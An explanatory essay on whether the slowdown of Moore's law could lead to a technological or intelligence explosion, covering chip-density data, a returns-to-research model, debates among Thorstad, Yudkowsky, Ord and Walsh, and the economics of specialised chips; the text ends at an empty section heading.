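# Would the end of Moore's law bring a technological explosion?

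## Moore's law, its slowdown, and what a technological explosion would be

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, an American chemist who later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. The chip industry kept close to the pace he described for decades, but has now slowed. Much of modern research and industry depends on cheap computing, and forecasts of how the slowdown will affect technology as a whole differ widely. Some writers expect it to hold back progress. Others expect it to lead engineers to take up good ideas they could ignore while transistors kept shrinking. Still others think it matters little, because artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up research using existing chips. The most dramatic outcome under discussion is a technological explosion, a period in which technology in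 general advances many times faster than before.

### Transistors, chips and what Moore claimed

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The Soft Machines blog post *Moore's Law, past and future* describes the standard kind, in which current flows through a silicon channel between two contacts, and a metal electrode over the channel, the gate, controls the flow. A handful of transistors can carry out one step of logic, and a processor needs millions or billions of them. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors and their wiring. According to Intel's *Moore's Law graph*, Robert Noyce conceived his version in 1959 at Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore directed research.

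In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that at any given time, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point, too many of the finished chips have defects and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cheapest number was about 50. Moore observed that it had roughly doubled every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years, bringing it to 65,000 in 1975. He also expected each component to cost a tenth as much by 1970.

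Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, estimated that chip complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years, and split that growth into three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more tightly. Together, these account for a factor of 640, which leaves about 100 for what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways to waste less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components. He thought cleverness could add only one more factor of four. He expected the other two sources to continue, so he predicted that the doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the 1970s. This is the version most people now mean by Moore's law.

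Moore's law has already slowed once, within fifteen years of its starting point, and Moore explained in advance why it would. Progress in chips comes from several sources, and when one is exhausted, progress slows but doesn't stop. The recent slowdown follows much the same pattern.

### Four trends with one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least four trends: transistor density (transistors per unit area of chip), clock speed (how many steps a processor takes per second), the power each transistor uses, and price-performance (how much computation a given sum of money buys). For about thirty years all four improved together, so there was little reason to distinguish them.

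Dennard scaling explains why shrinking transistors made chips faster as well as denser. In the 1970s, Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the effect of reducing a transistor's dimensions and operating voltage by the same factor, *k*. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) times the square of the voltage times the frequency at which it switches. Capacitance falls by a factor of *k*, the square of the voltage falls by *k*², and the frequency can rise by *k*, so the power per transistor falls by *k*². But *k*² as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per unit area stays constant. With *k* at about 1.4, a new generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area, each running 40% faster, with no extra heat. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster on the same power per unit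 area.

Dennard scaling failed because voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is off, so each shrink produced more heat per unit area, and designers could no longer raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) dates the plateau in clock speeds to 2005. According to Hennessy and Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019), Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost vanished by 2012. Designers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can run in parallel. If 1% of a program has to run in sequence, 64 processors speed it up less than 40-fold.

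Density kept growing on schedule for longer, and its slowdown is harder to date. Hennessy and Patterson compared Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 projection. They date the slowdown to about 2000 and put the shortfall at roughly 15-fold by 2018. That is nearly four doublings, so at Moore's rate of one doubling every two years, Intel was almost eight years behind. If the whole gap opened after 2000, the transistor count doubled about every three and a half years on average and still grew more than thirtyfold by 2018. Intel had unusual trouble with a new manufacturing process late in that period, so the 15-fold figure probably overstates the shortfall for the industry as a whole.

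Soft Machines instead measures the smallest area a transistor could occupy given the spacing of gates and wires. By that measure, density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and a little more slowly until 2009. A redesigned transistor, with its channel standing up from the chip like a fin, then kept the trend going for about another decade, and it levelled off markedly only with the newest generation. Both accounts find a slowdown, but they date it some twenty years apart, partly because one counts transistors in products and the other measures what a factory could make in principle.

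Hutcheson (2025), who had championed Moore's law for more than forty years, argued in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost of processing a given area of silicon now rises faster than transistor density. If so, each new generation of chips makes transistors more expensive, and the law has ended by Moore's 1965 criterion, which was based on the lowest cost per component.

Yet the chips that AI runs on kept delivering more computation per dollar. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia, the dominant supplier, released for data centres up to 2025. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Their peak speed per dollar grew by 41% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers and by 31% for 32-bit numbers, doubling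 about every 2 and 2.5 years respectively. This is compatible with more expensive transistors, because Nvidia got more useful arithmetic out of each one by adding circuits that only multiply matrices and moving to shorter numbers, which take less chip area to process.

However, the gains have been larger for training neural networks than for scientific simulations such as climate models. The speed of the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations need grew by only 20% to 40% a year, before adjusting for rising prices, and Nvidia has cut back 64-bit performance in its latest products. The rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory improved by about 8% a year per dollar. The speeds are also theoretical maximums, and a single growth rate fitted to eighteen years of data would hide any recent change in the trend.

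### The newest data

Moore's law is usually shown as a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant growth rate. Our World in Data concludes from this line that the law has held for more than half a century. The line can stay straight even if density growth has slowed, partly because of which chips are plotted. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023), which covers 1971 to 2021, shows only the highest transistor count of each year. A manufacturer can raise that number by making a bigger chip, or by joining several pieces of silicon and selling them as one. Nvidia has joined pieces this way since 2024, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, because its chips had grown close to the largest area that the patterning equipment can expose at once.

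In *What's next for computing?*, Jonathan Koomey (2026), a researcher known for work on the energy use of computers, instead plotted the average transistor count of each year's central processors from 1975 to 2025, next to a line that doubles every two years. He used the geometric mean, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". An average tracks what manufacturers typically sell, so it is closer to Moore's original idea of the economical chip, although it too can shift when the mix of products changes. The data come from a collection that Koomey and colleagues at MIT spent about two years merging and extending. They released it publicly on 17 November 2026 as the MIT Processor Database (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). It covers both central processors and GPUs, so anyone can now test whether a claim about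 the slowdown holds for a different choice of chips.

The factories tell the story more directly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, publishes how much each manufacturing process gains over an earlier one. The names of the processes ("5 nm", "2 nm") once referred to a real length on the chip. They no longer do, and Soft Machines treats them as pure marketing. The density gains are more informative:

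| Step between TSMC processes | Logic circuits | Whole chip | On-chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 nm" to "7 nm" | 3× | – | – |
| "5 nm" to "3 nm" (N3E) | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.06× |
| "3 nm" (N3E) to "2 nm" (N2) | up to 1.2× | 1.15× | 1.11× |
| Improved "2 nm" (N2P) to A16 | – | up to 1.10× | – |

The first and last rows and the second row's logic figure come from TSMC. The second row's whole-chip figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*, the logic and whole-chip figures for N2 from Tom's Hardware, and the memory column from *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* on the German site Hardwareluxx. The first row somewhat overstates past progress, since its threefold gain covers two steps, with a "10 nm" process in between. Each of those steps still gave about 1.7×, against 1.2× now. Memory has gained least, and it fills a good part of most processors, which is one reason whole chips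 gain less than their logic does.

TSMC began volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025, roughly two and a half years after N3E. If the density of a whole chip kept rising by 15% in that time, it would double in about twelve years. One step is weak evidence for a trend, and TSMC promises a somewhat larger gain from the process it plans for 2028. N2 also uses 25% to 30% less power than N3E at the same speed, so a data centre short of electricity could get at least a third more computing from each watt. In the 1990s, though, buyers got much larger gains in density, speed and efficiency, all at the same time.

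The "end of Moore's law" therefore has a fairly modest meaning, which is that improvement no longer comes at a constant rate. Doublings that once took two years now take longer, and by the latest figures perhaps a good deal longer. But improvement did not stop in any particular year, and according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, whether the law has ended depends on which metric one picks. Physics does set a limit. According to the Simons Foundation's article, features narrower than about five nanometres will probably never work, because electrons tunnel across such small gaps. The "2 nm" process is not a counterexample, since its name bears little relation to the size of its features.

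### What would count as an explosion

Computing power that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in two decades. This is steady exponential growth, since each doubling takes as long as the one before, though it may have felt explosive to people who lived through the 1980s and 1990s. It is easy to confuse with a one-off gain, which raises performance once without changing the later growth rate, and with accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

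Nvidia's move to 16-bit arithmetic and matrix circuits is an example of a one-off gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it made 16-bit work roughly ten times as fast. Manufacturers have since moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but the authors think it implausible that these reductions can continue, and a number cannot have fewer than one bit.

All three patterns in the table below start at a level of 1. In the second column, the level doubles every two years. The third column adds a single tenfold gain in year 3 to the same doubling. In the fourth column, the first doubling takes two years, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

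| Year | Steady exponential | With a one-off tenfold gain | Shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 80 | 28 |
| 7 | 11 | 113 | 150 |
| 7.5 | 13 | 135 | 797 |

The doublings in the last column take 2 years, then 1.5, then 1.125 and so on, each three-quarters as long as the one before. Their total never exceeds 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 years, so the formula gives an infinite level in year 8. In reality some input runs out first, and the formula doesn't show when. If the ratio is exactly 1, growth is a steady exponential. If it is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, as is now happening with transistor density.

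In year 4, an observer would probably mistake the one-off gain for the explosion, because that gain looks spectacular while the accelerating series is barely above the steady one. A burst of progress after a slowdown in chips is therefore weak evidence of an explosion. Doubling times after the burst are better evidence, and whether they keep shrinking depends on how strongly the results of research feed back into research.

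In these arguments, an explosion usually comes from accelerating growth, but it could also come from a lasting switch to a faster rate. If doubling every two years gave way to doubling every two months, technology would advance many times faster than before, even if the growth rate then stayed constant.

The word "general" in the definition also matters. Soft Machines objects to treating Moore's law as an emblem of accelerating change everywhere, as some writers do, because at any given time some technologies are accelerating while others stagnate or even go backwards. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress in AI accelerates rapidly as a result, would be narrower. It could happen while, say, construction and farming carried on much as before.

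### Two forms of the question

The question of whether the end of Moore's law would bring such an explosion can mean two things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the other.

In its first form, the question is whether the slowdown itself would cause an acceleration. That would require faster progress than if transistors had kept shrinking at the old pace. Doubling every two years multiplies transistor density by 32 in ten years, while the pace of TSMC's latest step would multiply it by about 1.8. Other gains resulting from the slowdown would therefore have to multiply progress by about 18 within the decade just to match the old trend.

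Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who worked on both the processor database and the Nvidia study, doubts that other sources of progress can make up such losses in many fields. In ZDNET's *As Moore's Law slows, high-end applications may feel the effect*, he warns that innovation in areas such as weather forecasting and drug discovery may suffer. In the OECD essay *The end of Moore’s Law?*, Kressel is more hopeful and calls fears of stagnating computing power premature, though avoiding stagnation would fall far short of an explosion.

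The second form of the question is whether an acceleration could happen despite the slowdown. In this form, the slowdown is an obstacle, or perhaps irrelevant, and the argument requires a source of growth that doesn't depend on ever-cheaper transistors.

Two of the proposed mechanisms give the slowdown a causal part:

- While ordinary chips improved quickly, a specialised chip (one built to do a single class of computation well) or a carefully optimised program could lose its lead before it had repaid its cost, and slower shrinking gives both more time to pay off.
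- A stall in chips changes the size of any hardware overhang, a stock of compute (computing power available for a purpose) that new AI software could put to far greater use at once.

The rest could operate whether or not transistors keep shrinking:

- In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and code of AI on the hardware that exists, and the improved systems then do the next round of work.
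- In the chip-technology loop, AI systems improve the design and performance of chips, including by means other than smaller transistors.
- In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories, so that compute grows through the sheer number of chips.
- Faster computing and more capable AI could speed up research in other fields, and without this step an intelligence explosion would stay inside computing.

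## When feedback makes research speed up

Better technology leads to more research, which leads to better technology. An AI system that improves AI is part of this feedback loop, and so is a chip that helps engineers design its successor. But each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find, so research speeds up only if the capacity to do it grows faster than the difficulty. A simple model reduces this comparison to a single number, which must be above 1 for the loop to keep accelerating.

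### A test for acceleration

Let A stand for the level of a technology, such as transistor density or the efficiency of AI software, and let K stand for all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

A = K^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times the technology doubles when total effort doubles. At r = 2, doubling the effort quadruples the level of technology. At r = 0.5, doubling the level takes four times the effort.

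To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. This factor is above 1 for every positive r, which means that doublings always get harder. Now suppose that machines do the research, and that a better technology lets them do proportionally more of it, so that effort per year is proportional to A. After each doubling the machines do twice as much research a year. The next doubling then takes

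2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes two years.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 29 years | 107 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 20 years | no limit |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3 months | 8.7 years | 9.7 years |
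| 5 | 0.57 | 5 days | 4.68 years | 4.70 years |

At r = 1, capacity and difficulty grow at the same pace, so the result is a steady exponential. In the previous section's accelerating series, each doubling took three-quarters as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7.

When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so, as in that series, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. At r = 1.5, the formula has the technology reaching infinity after 9.7 years. No real technology will do so, because atoms have a fixed size, energy and factories are finite, and experiments take time. These limits must eventually lower r.

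Whether growth at r = 1.5 looks like an explosion depends largely on how far the limit is above the starting level. If the limit is ten times the starting level, growth reaches it in 5.2 years, compared with 6.6 years for steady growth, and few people would call that an explosion. If the limit is a million times the starting level, the last thousandfold increase takes less than eleven months.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, argued on the Princeton CITP blog in 2018 that exponential growth need not be explosive. He had already ruled out faster-than-exponential growth because a growth rate can't become infinite. A savings account paying 1% grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Moore's law multiplied computing power roughly ten-billion-fold, and society changed gradually. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats every exponential curve as an explosion. But growth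 can outpace an exponential for years without becoming infinite, so a finite world doesn't rule out acceleration. An exponential with a short enough doubling time would also be explosive.

### The research behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-documented case for estimating r. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research effort behind it in "effective" researchers, dividing the research spending of chip makers and equipment suppliers by the wages of highly educated workers so that higher pay would not count as more research. They found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

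The data run from 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21.5 times in that period. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of roughly 5. Dividing the annual growth rates gives the same answer, since density grew by about 35% a year and effort by about 7%, with continuous compounding.

This shortcut uses effort per year, while the model uses total effort to date. The two grow at the same rate only if effort has been rising steadily for a long time, and chip research was young in 1971. If all the work before then amounted to five years at the 1971 level, total effort grew about 52-fold by 2014 and r is 3.8, which is still well above 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in chips fell by about 0.2% for every 1% rise in density, which also implies a high r, about 1 / 0.2 = 5.

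The 18-fold figure is better known as evidence against an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue against the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that good ideas, like fish in a pond, get harder to find as the easy ones are taken. New drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. In his view, replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because easy ideas are scarce no matter who is looking for them.

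Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but that alone doesn't determine whether progress slows. At r = 5, each doubling of density takes about 15% more research effort than the last. If research were automated and its amount grew in proportion to density, each doubling would also double the effort available. The same data would then imply that progress accelerates sharply, even as research gets harder.

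In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. He used Moore's law to suggest that recalcitrance could fall as systems improve. Thorstad answers that it has risen, since a doubling of hardware takes 18 times the effort it once did. But Bostrom's definition concerns effort per unit, not per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors per unit area as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. For hardware, the figures therefore support Bostrom better than Thorstad allows, though they may not apply to intelligence.

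Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already drawn the optimistic lesson from chips in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He noted that Intel's investment in research and factories grew exponentially, but that the computing power of its chips grew at a faster exponential rate. He also objected to treating Moore's law as if it depended only on time, because engineers produce the doublings and faster engineers should produce them faster. The futurist Ray Kurzweil replied that the work might get harder at the same rate as the engineers got smarter, which would keep the law on schedule. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match, and in the model they match only at r = 1.

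Even so, an r of 5 is a poor forecast of what automated chip research would achieve. The chip industry benefited from work outside its research budget, including university physics and the computers engineers use to design chips, so crediting all the progress to its own researchers overstates r. Progress also required increasingly expensive factories, which extra researchers can't replace. Finally, the calculation assumes that doubling density doubles research. Between 1971 and 2014, density rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, because people did the research and their number didn't depend on density.

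Twice as many researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much because they duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If they achieve only 1.4 times as much, the historical record is still compatible with acceleration under automation, but each doubling would take 0.76 times as long as the last instead of 0.57.

The most serious problem is that r may not stay the same. TSMC's latest manufacturing step raised whole-chip density by 15% in about two and a half years, or 5.6% a year. If research effort still grows by about 7% a year, r for that step is only about 0.8. This estimate is rough because it uses a single step and an assumed growth rate for effort, and it leaves out the savings in power. But if the industry keeps raising its research effort while density grows more slowly, r has fallen, and the slowdown of Moore's law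 is largely that fall. Using r = 5 from the decades of faster progress to predict the coming ones therefore ignores the slowdown.

A figure for chips also doesn't apply to technology in general. Bloom and colleagues found ideas getting harder to find in every area they studied, but diminishing returns were milder for chips than for their other cases. Estimates of r are far less certain for AI software than for chips.

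### From computing power to research

Even a high r for hardware starts an intelligence explosion only if more computing power makes AI better at research, or at least able to do more of it. Thorstad doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

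Felten emphasizes the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen almost linearly for more than thirty years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. He argues that if designing better machines is like chess, so that the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. In the model above, this is close to r = 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, though he accepts that nobody can be sure.

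However, the straight line depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% at any level, so each extra 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Chess programs' linear improvement in Elo is therefore exponential improvement in odds. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, made the corresponding point against believers in an explosion, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale.

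A chess graph therefore can't settle the question for either side. The feedback loop depends on how much a gain in ability adds to research, and neither Elo nor winning odds measure that. Thorstad's challenge still stands in another form. Anyone who describes AI as a thousand times more intelligent should explain what unit they are using and why a thousandfold increase would give AI the powers the argument requires.

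Some economic models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency. If an AI system can already do a researcher's work, halving the computing power it needs lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, though none of them is any smarter. Ord notes that this is really a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on its intelligence.

The efficiency argument works only if copies of an AI system count as additional researchers. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply by Tom Davidson and a co-author to Thorstad and other sceptics, assumes that they do. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that running two copies isn't like hiring two people, who bring different training and ideas, and that language models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. The co-author answered that the copies would work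 on different tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. The co-author also argued that hiring has diminishing returns, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates but could copy its best engineer without limit. The commenter agreed that a few copies of a talented engineer would roughly multiply output, but expected a whole company of them to share the same blind spots.

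Each point seems right for a different kind of work. Copies are most useful where research splits into many separate experiments, and least useful where everyone is stuck until someone has a new idea. When there are already many copies, doubling them probably less than doubles the research, as the example of duplicated work showed, so research speeds up more slowly.

In a related objection, Walsh argues that faster chips alone won't produce intelligence, just as a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This counts against the idea that faster hardware will turn a weak system into a strong one. It has little force when a system already does useful research, because running that system faster produces more research per year.

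Walsh puts more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself, and every advance in the algorithms had come from human effort. That part of the argument is now out of date, because AI has since found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped to write the code of new AI systems. Ord also lists an experiment in which AI ran its own trials to improve other AI systems. These examples show that the feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is. Walsh's wider point is that people, too, find it much easier to learn a task than to get better at learning.

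There is also little historical evidence on how a designer's ability affects their designs. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems by citing Alan Turing, whose designs were far better than average though his ability was only a little above it. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been just as intelligent without designing any computers.

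### Why the time per round matters

Yudkowsky thinks the central question is the return on reinvesting intelligence, meaning how much a system's work on improving itself makes it better at further improvement. He illustrates this with the first nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite that physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Splitting atoms release neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one.

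In the Chicago reactor, each round of fission multiplied the neutron level by 1.0006, and it doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of split atoms. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same factor, the rounds would have been shorter and the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast.

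Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", reinvestment brings less and less. Moore's law ends partly because faster chips achieve little more than the old ones, which leaves Intel with no reason to build new factories.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over work across the economy and moves it to a faster exponential.
- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI system rewrites its software or obtains more hardware within a short time, without waiting for new chip factories.

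The actual slowdown of Moore's law is weak evidence for a fizzle, because it came from leaking transistors and costlier manufacturing. Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is more likely. One of his reasons is that human brains have stayed much the same throughout the history of technology, while AI could reinvest its gains in a larger or faster mind. Another is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But evolution and engineering are very different, and some of the evidence he lists points against an explosion, including the linear gains in chess. He also suspects that science makes only a constant amount of progress each year despite much larger investments. He concludes that no single historical curve will settle the question and asks for models of the underlying causes, which is a reasonable research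 programme but leaves the size of the returns open.

Long rounds are one of the main obstacles for hardware. Thorstad observes that making better chips means mining materials, building plants and supplying power, and that a single slow step can hold up the rest. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. For AI research, computing power for experiments might be such a step. The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speed-up would still be large, even if research did not keep accelerating.

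### The possible shapes of growth

Ord works out how the length of a round affects the mathematics. Many models of an intelligence explosion, including the one in this section, set the rate of progress proportional to a power of A. In this section's model the exponent is 2 − 1/r, which is 4/3 when r = 1.5 and 1.8 when r = 5. In such equations, any exponent above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this result comes partly from the choice of equation. If progress is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

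A more important correction is that improvement happens in steps. Each new AI system needs to be designed, trained and tested before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never drops below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total can't become infinite in that period, however large the gains.

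Ord proves that infinite growth in finite time requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and gains that add up without limit. Very large gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without bound, so A doesn't become infinite in finite time even if each round multiplies it by an astronomical number.

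An early model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff satisfies both conditions. Suppose artificial researchers keep Moore's law going, and each doubling of computing speed makes them work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. This amounts to an infinite r, because no doubling in the model needs more research than the one before. The Moore's law data contradict that assumption, and a new generation of chips can't come out every few minutes.

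Walsh argues from diminishing returns that if each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. This is correct, but the limit depends on how fast the gains shrink. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, yet their sum has no upper limit. Walsh gives no evidence that AI would follow the halving series, so the argument shows that endless self-improvement can produce a modest result, not that it will.

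Walsh also appeals to limits on what any intelligence can do. Some problems can't be solved by any computer, and others need so many steps that even exponential growth in computing wouldn't make them practical to solve. A weakness of this argument is that engineers don't need perfect solutions. Walsh concedes that much of AI relies on methods that work well enough in practice, and that the limits could lie far above human intelligence.

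Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum. Developing a successor to today's machines for printing chip patterns could take decades, improving the main training run of an AI model takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they soon run out. If each round still multiplies A by a constant factor, human research first produces an ordinary exponential, then growth accelerates as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

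The acceleration in this picture is real but temporary, and it makes the evidence harder to interpret. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching a point where it became infinite, though the first three months would look like the approach to one. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive because the outcome depends on r over the whole range of future improvement. Ord adds that measurements of AI are too rough to predict the outcome when r is near the threshold. More useful evidence would include whether r is rising or falling and how short the leading AI companies' generation times can become.

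Past acceleration doesn't settle the question either. Thorstad calls the predicted growth extraordinary and asks for extraordinary evidence. A defender can answer that population and economic growth sped up over most of human history, and the economist Michael Kremer found growth rates roughly proportional to population over a million years. But a 1960 model extended the population trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion around 2100.

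Growth that fell far short of infinite would still matter. *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which it presents as much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Ord makes a similar point with a case that has no ongoing acceleration. If automation took AI research along the same course at a steady ten times the human pace, each year would bring a decade of progress.

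## Designs and software that steady shrinking discouraged

For decades, anyone who wanted a faster computer could get one by waiting two years, so unusual chip designs and carefully written programs were rarely worth the effort. Slower shrinking makes them worth pursuing, which is the most direct argument that the end of Moore's law could release a burst of progress. The change in incentives is real, and some of it can be quantified. How much progress it releases depends on how large the neglected gains are and whether each one makes the next easier to get.

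### How long a better design stays ahead

Suppose a company sets out to design a chip that does some task ten times as fast as today's ordinary chips. If ordinary chips double in speed every D years, they will reach that speed in D × log₂(10), or about 3.3 × D, years. That is 6.6 years if they double every two years and 16.6 years if they double every five. If the company takes three years to develop its chip, it has 3.6 years to sell a faster product with two-year doubling and 13.6 years with five-year doubling. Slowing ordinary progress by a factor of 2.5 therefore makes the selling time almost four times as long.

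| Advantage when development starts | Years on sale before ordinary chips catch up, if they double every 2 years | The same, if they double every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | none | 2.0 |
| 3× | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| 100× | 10.3 | 30.2 |

The slowdown in shrinking matters most for moderately better designs. At the old pace, ordinary chips caught up with a twofold advantage before the better design went on sale, but a hundredfold advantage was still worth having.

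This calculation assumes that the company never updates its chip, but in practice it could have the same design made with newer manufacturing and keep its advantage. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) allows for this. In its model, specialised chips and ordinary processors can both use the latest manufacturing, but fewer buyers share the cost of creating a specialised chip. The paper puts that cost at about $80 million for leading-edge technology in 2018, or $30 million for an older generation. For the same money, a buyer in the model can choose either one specialised chip or a series of steadily improving ordinary processors.

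When ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, a specialised chip that was 100 times as fast had to sell about 83,000 units to be worthwhile, and one that was twice as fast had to sell about a million. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, those thresholds fall to 15,000 and 81,000. A market of roughly 80,000 chips could therefore justify a twofold speedup, where it once required a hundredfold one. But spreading a fixed cost of $80 million over 81,000 chips instead of a million raises it from $80 to nearly $1,000 per chip, which buyers will accept only if ordinary processors won't soon overtake the chip.

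Software adds to the cost of switching to a specialised chip. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, Thompson and Spanuth estimated that rewriting a program for one costs $11 per line of code, so a million-line program would cost $11 million. AI systems that write code should have lowered that figure.

The slowdown in ordinary chips makes specialised chips more attractive as a group, but it doesn't give any one company a long lead over its competitors. In IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018), Patterson, a Turing Award winner, said that the speed of a single program had grown by only 3% the year before. At that rate, a tenfold lead over ordinary chips would last 78 years. But Patterson also counted at least 45 start-ups building hardware for machine learning, and one of them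 would presumably have a better chip long before then.

### Small firms and long-lived machines

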